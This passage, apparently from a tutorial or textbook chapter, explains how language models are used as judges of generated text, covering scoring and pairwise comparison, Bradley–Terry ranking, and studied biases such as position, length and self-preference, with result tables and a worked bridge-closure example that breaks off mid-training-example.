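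Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on summaries of 20 articles and on 1,000 short machine-written stories. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| | Explicit (ChatGPT) | Implicit (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| Summaries: consistency | 43.3 | 35.2 |
| Summaries: fluency | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| Summaries: relevance | 46.0 | 28.1 |
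| Stories: overall quality | 49.9 | 37.9 |

Chen and colleagues recommend explicit scores, but their comparison doesn't isolate the scoring method, because ChatGPT's probabilities were unavailable and the implicit scores came from a different model. The implicit scores also fell in a narrow range. Still, they did better on pairs of stories that people had rated almost equally, with a Kendall correlation of 27.9 against 16.8 for explicit scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that the implicit scores' decimals separated stories that would have received the same whole-number score.

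Results on the expected score depend partly on how one measures agreement. With GPT-3.5, using the expected score raised G-Eval's average Spearman correlation on *SummEval* from 0.346 to 0.401. With GPT-4, the Spearman correlation rose slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, but the Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. The usual tie-adjusted version of Kendall's tau leaves many tied pairs out of its denominator, so giving two close texts the same score is less risky than ranking them. Kim and colleagues, who also used Kendall's tau, tested four open models. On all four, printed numbers did better with the guidelines written for human raters, but expected scores did better with guidelines adapted from G-Eval. Merging nearly equal scores also raised the correlation of their 13-billion-parameter judge from 0.482 to 0.502, which may be another effect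 of ties.

More recent work favours the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that it consistently beat the most likely score, whether the judge rated one text, compared two or ranked several. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. Weighting the scores by token probability slightly improved the correlation with expert assessments, for which they had only departmental averages. Asking the model to write a percentage for each score instead made the correlation substantially worse.

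### Early evidence that prompted scores track human ratings

The experiments that established prompted judges used models that are now several generations old, so their numerical results are mainly of historical interest. Their designs still show what this kind of experiment can and can't establish.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave models the same instructions and questions as human raters. Three certified English teachers and four models rated 200 human-written stories and 200 GPT-2 stories for grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the writing prompt. The teachers, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT all rated the human-written stories higher on all four criteria. The two weaker models did not rate either set clearly higher.

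The test was easy because GPT-2 wrote noticeably worse than people. On individual stories, the Kendall correlation between text-davinci-003's ratings and the teachers' was 0.38 to 0.43 for relevance but only 0.12 to 0.22 for the other criteria. The teachers also disagreed with each other. Their ratings of how enjoyable the GPT-2 stories were had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.21, which is less agreement than expected by chance, so no judge could have matched them closely.

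G-Eval ran a harder test, because programs wrote every *SummEval* summary. With GPT-4, its average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.514, compared with 0.474 for UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation. With text-davinci-003, it was 0.401, slightly below the 0.417 that GPTScore got from the same model's likelihoods. On this dataset, then, prompting beat likelihood only when the model was strong enough. The advantage was much clearer on the heavily reworded XSum summaries, where the correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.159 for BARTScore, 0.406 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5 and 0.537 for G-Eval with GPT-4.

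The Eval4NLP 2023 competition isolated the effect of the prompt by fixing everything else. Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models*, allowed six open models and banned fine-tuning. They took the test texts from Wikipedia articles created after 15 July 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Among entries using models under 25 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues came first on summaries with a Kendall correlation of 0.633. BERTScore got 0.578, and a plain prompt to a 7-billion-parameter model got 0.560. (Kim and colleagues' own paper gives 0.502. The organisers later dropped 154 examples from before they had cleared up some misunderstandings with the annotators, which probably explains much of the difference.)

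### Asking for reasons

Chiang and Lee's study of explanations compared four ways of asking ChatGPT to answer. These are its Pearson correlations with human ratings on *SummEval*:

| Requested answer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
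| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Reasoning can't account for all of the gain. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the rating can't influence the rating, and most of the "free" answers contained only a number. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating picks one that is easier to justify. Alternatively, "score only" may have been a bad instruction for ChatGPT.

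Other studies found less benefit from asking the model for its reasoning. Chen and colleagues got a Spearman correlation of 49.9 on stories with a plain prompt and 47.2 when ChatGPT gave reasons first. The reasons were similar from story to story and mostly negative, and the scores followed them. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on the ratings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that removing the reasoning often improved a judge, particularly when its score was the mean of the judgment distribution.

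Sampling may explain much of the conflict. Once a model has written an argument for a score of 4, it gives almost all its probability to 4, so the expected score is little different from the score it writes. Chiang and Lee avoided this by averaging 20 answers, each with its own argument. Hu and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 fit this explanation. When the model wrote an analysis before rating, the average correlation was 0.52 if they averaged several random samples, but 0.43 with the randomness turned off. An evaluator who can make only one call per text may therefore get better results by skipping the reasoning and using the probabilities of the possible scores.

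The reasons a model writes for its scores are useful for finding mistakes, but they also contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked 36 explanations from a 13-billion-parameter model and found invented information in 36% of them. Adding an example of a well-explained rating to the prompt cut the share to 6%.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric describes what each score means, as the five lines in the Harwick prompt do. More detail doesn't always help. When Chen and colleagues replaced a general description with a five-level rubric, the correlation on stories fell from 49.9 to 46.1. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, adding guidelines also tended to lower correlations. But Kim and colleagues raised the Kendall correlation of a 13-billion-parameter model from 0.304 to 0.434 by replacing a brief prompt with detailed guidelines.

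The origins of the guidelines may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues adapted theirs from the instructions that the *SummEval* raters had followed, while Chen and colleagues suspect that their rubric didn't match the standards of the people who rated the stories. A rubric can improve agreement with human raters only if it describes how they rated the text. Someone with no existing ratings to match may still want a detailed rubric, because it makes the standard explicit.

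A checklist replaces the single rating with yes-or-no questions, and the score is usually the share of questions the text passes. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit for generating checklists, distinguishes those written for one input from those shared across a whole collection.

A checklist's questions determine what it measures. Suppose a checklist for the Harwick article tests whether a summary names the right bridge, gives the right length of closure, gives the right starting date and mentions the rust. Summary B fails one of the four questions because it omits the date. Summary C also fails one, but because it makes a false statement. The checklist counts omissions and errors alike, so it can't measure consistency. Checking whether each fact the summary mentions is correct would separate the two.

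*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve evaluation. Even questions that lowered agreement with human ratings often overlapped with questions people had written. This could mean that the questions were poor, or that the human ratings did not reflect things people consider important when asked to list them.

### Lenient judges and sensitive prompts

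Some judges tend to give high scores. In the story experiment, text-davinci-003 gave human-written stories an average of 4.40 for relevance, while the teachers gave 3.35. ChatGPT scored enjoyment lower than the teachers did, at 2.44 against 3.78, partly because it marked down violent or rude stories. Chiang and Lee argue that such differences do no harm as long as the same judge rates every system. This is true if the judge shifts every score by the same amount, but a lenient judge can also shrink the differences between scores. The teachers rated human stories 1.19 points more enjoyable than GPT-2's, while the gap in text-davinci-003's ratings was only 0.15. Expected scores help to recover such small differences. An evaluator who uses an absolute pass mark also needs some human ratings to calibrate it.

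The wording of the prompt can change which judge looks best. Leiter and Eger found that switching the requested scale from "0 to 100" to "−1 to +1" could change the ranking of models considerably, while switching to "−100 to 100" hardly changed it. The best format also varied by model. Of the best prompts for LLaMA3-70B, 90% asked for a verbal label such as "catastrophic" or "marvelous", compared with 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2, a 13-billion-parameter model.

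Leiter and Eger's remedy is to test each feature of a prompt in many combinations and compare the median results. The median was a better predictor of performance on new data than the single best result, because the best of 720 prompts scores well partly by luck. Asking for an explanation may also make a judge less sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Chiang and Lee added a short opening that told ChatGPT to act as a human annotator, agreement with people fell sharply for the prompt that asked only for a number, but not for the prompts that asked for reasons.

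### When one criterion colours another

A judge may give a summary a low score for fluency because it contains a factual error. Hu and colleagues first suspected that judges confuse criteria in this way when GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion matched people's ratings of a different criterion better than their ratings of the same one. GPT-3.5's scores on the four *SummEval* criteria were also much more correlated with each other than the human experts' scores were.

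To test this directly, they took 1,000 good texts and damaged each in 18 ways, each meant to affect one criterion and any broader criteria that include it. They then had GPT-3.5 rate the originals and the damaged versions on 11 criteria, using detailed definitions of each. Forty human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each kind of damage should affect. The table shows the average number of points GPT-3.5 took off for three kinds of damage.

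| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | No contradiction of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Adding a conflicting fact to a text lowered its score for grammar almost as much as its score for contradiction, although the grammar was fine. Putting the sentences in the wrong order hardly changed any score, even though it should have lowered the one for coherence. GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data, was better at detecting relevant damage, but its scores were more affected by irrelevant damage. Prometheus, a judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's evaluations, did worst on both.

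Better definitions did not fix the problem. GPT-3.5 gave similar results with definitions at five levels of detail, although its scores for different criteria were somewhat more alike when the definitions were short. The oversensitivity to grammar and contradictions remained even when the prompt named no criterion, which suggests that the model relies on a general idea of quality. Hu and colleagues also tried telling the model to consider only the given criterion, having it list relevant problems before scoring, having it check its own evaluation, and giving it the definitions of the other criteria for contrast. Some of these methods helped a little, but none had a consistently large effect.

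Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt is worthwhile for getting an overall score. Kim and colleagues raised the Kendall correlation of a 13-billion-parameter model from 0.304 to 0.389 by asking for four separate ratings and averaging them. But Hu and colleagues found confusion between criteria even though they scored each one individually, so using a separate prompt doesn't guarantee that a score reflects only its own criterion.

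There is less evidence on newer models. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) measured how strongly pairs of criteria were correlated in human ratings and in model ratings. The human and model correlations for a pair differed by as much as 0.61, so judges still relate criteria differently from people, at least on that task. An evaluator can easily check for this problem with pairs of texts like Harwick summaries A and C, which differ only in "months" and "weeks". The two texts should get the same fluency score but very different consistency scores.

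## Prompting a model to compare two texts, and building a ranking

In *comparative assessment*, the evaluator shows the judge two candidate texts, asks which is better on some criterion, and builds a ranking from many such answers. The judge doesn't have to use a scoring scale consistently, and it can separate two texts that would both have scored 4. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) found that small open models that were almost useless at scoring texts could compare them fairly well.

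### From one comparison to a ranking

Their prompt contains the source and two summaries, labelled "Summary A" and "Summary B", and ends by asking which is more consistent with the source. For another criterion, the evaluator changes one word. The probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels, $w_i$ and $w_j$, after reading the prompt $\mathcal{P}$:

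$$p_{ij} = \frac{P(w_i \mid \mathcal{P})}{P(w_i \mid \mathcal{P}) + P(w_j \mid \mathcal{P})}$$

If the model gives "Summary A" a probability of 0.48 and "Summary B" 0.12, with the rest going to other words, then $p_{ij} = 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12) = 0.80$. As with scores, if the probabilities are hidden, we can prompt the model repeatedly and use the share of answers that choose text $i$ as $p_{ij}$.

The text with the higher probability wins the comparison. A text's *win ratio* is the number of comparisons it wins divided by the number it takes part in, and sorting the texts by win ratio gives the ranking.

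The order of the two texts can affect the answer, so a full set of comparisons includes each pair in both orders, which makes $N(N-1)$ comparisons for $N$ texts. For the 16 summaries of each *SummEval* article, comparing every pair takes 240 calls per criterion, while scoring each summary takes 16. For all 100 articles, the totals are 24,000 and 1,600 calls.

An evaluator can make fewer model calls by comparing only some pairs. *Random* selection draws from all the ordered pairs. *No-repeat* selection uses each pair in one order only, while *symmetric* selection uses both orders of every pair it includes. For the same number of calls, no-repeat selection covers twice as many pairs as symmetric selection. But when Liusie and colleagues tested both on coherence, their correlations with human ratings differed by only about 0.01.

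### How comparison did against scoring

These are Spearman correlations with human ratings on *SummEval*, multiplied by 100. The comparison rows use all 240 comparisons.

| Judge and method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B, score | 14.5 | 19.8 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| FlanT5-3B, G-Eval | 10.5 | 29.1 | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| FlanT5-3B, comparison | 51.2 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 44.8 |
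| Llama2-chat-13B, score | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Llama2-chat-13B, G-Eval | 53.2 | 33.7 | 16.5 | 38.3 |
| Llama2-chat-13B, comparison | 40.9 | 39.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 |
| ChatGPT, score | 45.1 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 43.9 |
| UniEval (trained) | 57.5 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 42.6 |

A model of 3 billion parameters prompted to compare texts did better than ChatGPT prompted to score them on three of the four criteria. G-Eval, which uses detailed prompts and expected scores, is a stronger baseline than plain scoring, but comparison did better than G-Eval in 12 of 16 cases across four models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The clearest exception was Llama2-chat-13B on coherence, where G-Eval reached 53.2.

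Some of the advantage over plain scoring may come from the extra calls. The scoring prompt produced one whole number from 1 to 10, with some randomness, while each summary's place in the ranking depended on 30 comparisons. The prompted scores also missed some of the information about quality that the models contained. Using the same FlanT5-3B, GPTScore, which needs only the likelihood of each summary, got 47.0 for coherence and 42.1 for fluency.

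UniEval still had the highest average, at 47.4 against 43.9 for FlanT5-3B's comparisons. But its developers had trained it on synthetic examples for particular criteria, and it did much worse on unfamiliar material. On individual podcast summaries, its correlation was 22.8, while comparisons by Llama2-chat-13B reached 45.5.

Comparison doesn't help if the judge can't interpret the source. In a test of whether sentences matched a set of structured facts, FlanT5-3B had a correlation of only 12.8 when comparing and 38.5 when scoring, although Llama2-chat-13B reached 53.5 by comparing. A ranking also doesn't measure absolute quality. Harwick summary C would rank above D, even though C gives the wrong closing time.

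By 2023, larger models could match people's preferences fairly well. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) repeated the test with 21 newer judges, which agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, and the kappas probably include them, so many of the disagreements may be about ties.

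### Position bias

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose a text because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then asked three models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, compared with 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1. All three tended to favour the first answer. The test was hard because the two answers were sometimes nearly indistinguishable. The label "Assistant A" also affected Claude-v1's verdicts. When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%.

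The bias can go the other way. In the *SummEval* experiments, Llama2-chat-13B chose the first summary in only 18% to 37% of comparisons. (The text of Liusie and colleagues describes a preference for the first summary, but most of the figures in their table show a preference for the second.)

Suppose a judge compares Harwick summaries B and C for consistency and picks whichever comes first, giving B a probability of 0.80 when B is first and C a probability of 0.60 when C is first. Zheng and colleagues count such contradictory verdicts as a tie. This is cautious, but it ignores that the judge chose B with a higher probability than it chose C.

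Liusie and colleagues instead adjust the threshold that the first text must pass so that each position wins half of all comparisons in the dataset. This requires no human ratings. If the threshold is 0.70, B passes with 0.80 when it comes first and C fails with 0.60 when it comes first, so B wins in both orders.

Another option is to average the two orders:

$$\tilde{p}_{BC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{BC} + (1 - p_{CB})\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 + 0.40) = 0.60$$

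B wins again. Whenever the threshold gives the same winner in both orders, averaging picks that winner too. But the threshold relies on the bias being equally strong for every pair. If the first text in another pair got a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.75 in the other, both would pass 0.70 and the two orders would still give different winners, while averaging would give the text with 0.90 a narrow win at 0.575. Unlike averaging, the threshold also works when the judge compares each pair in only one order, which halves the number of calls.

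Moving the threshold raised FlanT5-11B's accuracy on consistency from 70.3% to 76.7% of pairs, but raised its correlation with human ratings only from 37.2 to 39.7. The ranking already used both orders, so every summary had benefited equally often from the favoured position. (Developers who train a judge can also reduce the bias by including both orders in the training data.)

Many newer judges have little overall position bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half on MT-Bench. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A low figure doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, because errors in favour of the first position can cancel errors in favour of the second. When the order was swapped, the median of the 16 judges tested changed its verdict on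 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal this dependence on order either. Qwen 3 8B had the worst bias but agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs.

A low position bias on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs in *SummEval* on which the model's answer depended on the order of the texts. The model chose whichever text came second in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first in one.

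The layout of the prompt can also change which position a judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the position next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1.0%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. But the small models of 2023 mostly favoured the second summary even though the article came first.

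Letting the judge answer "equal" made the verdicts less consistent in six of the eight settings when it was the only change. Judges often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. The option worked better when the judge rated one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them. Together, the analysis and the "equal" option cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, relative to judging each criterion without either. But the judges also became much less decisive, calling at least half of the pairs equal in both orders and picking the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. There were no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the pairs they called equal really were.

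### Ranking from fewer comparisons

The win ratio is a poor guide when there are few comparisons. A text may have a high ratio because it happened to face weak opponents, and a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians also use to rank players from match results, takes the opponents into account. It gives each text a score $s_i$ and assumes that the probability of winning depends on the difference in scores:

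$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. The evaluator then looks for the scores that best fit the set $\mathcal{C}$ of comparisons, by maximising

$$\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{C}} \sigma(s_i-s_j)^{p_{ij}}\,\big(1-\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)^{1-p_{ij}}$$

In the *hard* version, $p_{ij}$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The *soft* version uses the judge's probability, so a narrow win has less effect than a clear one.

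Suppose a judge gives Harwick summary A a 0.70 probability of beating B, and B a 0.60 probability of beating C. The differences in score are $\ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85$ and $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$. Adding them gives A a lead of 1.25 over C, or a 0.78 chance of winning, so the model can rank the two without a direct comparison.

Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, treat this as an example of a *product of experts*. Each comparison is an "expert" that says how likely each possible difference between two scores is. Multiplying the experts gives the probability of a whole set of scores:

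$$p(s_1,\dots,s_N \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{C}} p(s_i - s_j \mid p_{ij})$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expert can be the soft Bradley–Terry curve or a normal distribution centred on a value proportional to $p_{ij} - 0.5$. With normal distributions, a least-squares formula gives the best scores directly, without a step-by-step search. The two kinds of expert usually gave very similar results.

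The table shows average Spearman correlations over the four *SummEval* criteria, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Win ratio, 48 comparisons | Soft Bradley–Terry, 48 comparisons | Win ratio, all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 34.1 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| FlanT5-11B | 31.2 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 30.8 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 33.2 | 38.1 |

With a fifth of the comparisons, the soft Bradley–Terry scores came within 2 points of the full win ratio for three of these judges, but not for Mistral-7B. Choosing the most informative pairs in advance, instead of at random, added about half a point. Large collections need a much smaller share of the possible comparisons. On a set of 1,056 stories, the scores mostly settled after about ten comparisons per story, although each story could be compared with 1,055 others.

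The same framework can correct position bias without judging each pair in both orders. The evaluator finds the average probability that the judge gives to the first text and shifts the experts to compensate. This average was 0.78 for one Llama2 model and 0.51 for Mistral-7B. For a given number of calls, the correction worked about as well as averaging the two orders, and often better when there were very few.

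Soft scores need access to the model's probabilities, and those probabilities have to be consistent with one another. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, note that the hard version sometimes ranks texts better when a judge's probabilities contradict each other, because it keeps only the winners. Their method combines several judges. It divides the difference in scores by a number $d_k$ for each judge $k$, so the modelled probability that judge $k$ prefers text $i$ to text $j$ is $\sigma((s_i - s_j)/d_k)$. A large $d_k$ means that the judge's probabilities depend only weakly on the difference in quality. The method estimates these numbers together with the text scores and needs no human ratings. It ranked texts better than simply averaging the judges. But if most of the judges share a bias, they will agree with one another and the method may treat them as reliable.

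### Cycles and conflicts with scores

A Bradley–Terry ranking puts all the texts in a single order, but a judge's preferences may not fit one, because the judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% however far apart the models were. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance on this measure.

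When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the ranking still changed depending on which model was the baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%. To reduce the number of comparisons, they match each new model against opponents close to its estimated level, so adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about 5 rounds instead of 19.

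Many cycles seem to come from unstable verdicts on close pairs. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, but only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets met this condition, depending on the judge and the layout. Stronger judges also produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found fewer with GPT-4o than with Llama-3.1-8B. Scoring each text separately avoids cycles because numbers always have an order.

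The scores a judge gives to answers separately may conflict with its comparisons of them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, counted a conflict when the higher-scoring answer did not win the comparison, or when one of two answers with equal scores won. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5, it had conflicts on 28.0% of pairs. Equal scores are common on a five-point scale, so many of these conflicts may occur only because the scale is too coarse.

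Wang and colleagues also examined sets of four answers. They counted a set as inconsistent if it contained a cycle or a contradiction between ties, such as A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties, which are less worrying than cycles. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a sensible judge might notice only the difference between A and C. The baseline method also recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers, which would have added many ties that the judge never chose.

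Their remedy changes how the evaluator reads the judge's answers and requires no training. For scores, the judge uses a 100-point scale, and the evaluator computes the expected score and converts it back to five points. For comparisons, the evaluator adds the probabilities of each outcome over the two orders:

$$m[k] = p_1[k] + p_2[-k], \qquad k \in \{1, 0, -1\}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the judge's probabilities in the two orders, and $k$ is 1 if the first text wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. The verdict is the outcome with the largest total. In the earlier example, B's total is $0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20$ and C's is $0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80$, so B wins, whereas the baseline would record a tie.

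| Judge | Score conflicts: printed score | Score conflicts: G-Eval | Score conflicts: TrustJudge | Inconsistent sets of four: baseline | Inconsistent sets of four: TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

G-Eval's expected score already achieved most of the reduction in score conflicts. The benefit for comparisons was much larger, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human-checked preferences on 81.5% of pairs, up from 78.7%. Part of this gain may come from fewer ties, because a tie counted as wrong whenever one answer was better.

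### Preference for longer texts

Judges may also prefer a text because it is long. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded list in front of the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers, and GPT-4 preferred 2.

Two measurements from 2026 give very different impressions of how much newer judges favor longer texts. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. But in the study of *Guardian* articles, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and they warn against assuming the result holds elsewhere. Correlations so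 close to zero are also surprising, because longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge should prefer them somewhat.

Neither measurement separates length from quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does so by comparing an answer with two altered versions, one padded with words that add no content and one shortened by cutting content. A judge that scores only by length and one that scores by quality would both prefer the original to the shortened version, but only the first would prefer the padded version to the original. Three of the five judges favoured padding, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while a Claude model leaned slightly against it at −0.12. All four of these judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so a judge can prefer complete answers and still favour padding.

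An evaluator can control for length before or after the judging. Zarei and colleagues had the models redraft their summaries until the lengths were close to a target, which reduced the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57%. But the judge then sees summaries the models would not normally have written. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a statistical alternative, the *length-controlled win rate*, which estimates the effect of length on the judge's preferences and removes it. It also describes research suggesting that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, removing the whole effect of length would penalise some answers for being more useful.

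### Preference for the judge's own writing

A judge may favour text it wrote. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. Both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether this was a real preference.

The main difficulty in measuring self-preference bias is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that an ordinary win rate cannot separate bias from real differences in quality. To separate them, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own response with a "gold" judgement of the response's quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

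Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still overstates the problem. A model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion. They took cases in which judge $J$'s answer $o_J$ was worse than a rival answer $o_R$. They then replaced it with another model's answer $o_K$, which was also worse than the rival, and measured how the judge's vote changed:

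$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

Here $s_J$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer in the brackets. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1% and other models' inferior answers about 32.3%, so only 6.8 points were specific to its own writing.

Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Some models still had a clear bias. For example, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. The researchers used other models to judge which text was worse in summaries and other open-ended tasks, so these results are less certain than those for questions with known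 answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and also found that an apparent self-preference disappeared after adjusting for quality. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap between its ratings of its own work and of others' work, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's work highly too.

Using a different model as the judge may not remove the problem entirely. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured text from other models in their own family, including one that adjusted for quality. Where possible, an evaluator ranking several systems should use a judge unrelated to any of them, or check whether judges from different families produce the same ranking.

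## Training a judge to grade and compare

Prompting can work around a judge's biases, such as position bias, but can't remove them. Fine-tuning can reduce them, and it can also make a usable judge out of a model that fails when only prompted. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, gave a judging prompt to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and it failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of questions. After fine-tuning, it always produced them.

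### The training procedure

The developer first collects instructions and responses to them, preferably from several models of different quality, so that the training data includes bad answers as well as good ones. People or a stronger teacher model then evaluate the responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends getting reasons as well as scores from the teacher, fine-tuning a smaller model on them (a method called *distillation*), and testing the smaller model against human labels not used in training.

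The developer also has to choose a fixed format for the training examples, because the judge learns the format along with how to judge. Below is a complete training example in JudgeLM's format, with shortened instructions and two of the Harwick summaries as the answers. The scores and explanation are invented.

> Input
>
> Question: Summarise this article in one sentence. Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for six months from 3 March. Engineers had found rust in two of its eight supports. The repairs will cost £1.2 million, and buses will take Station Road until the bridge reopens.
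>
> Answer 1: The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close for six weeks from 3 March while workers repair two rusty supports.
>
> Answer 2: The Mill Street bridge in Harwick will close for six months from 3 March while workers repair two rusty supports.
>
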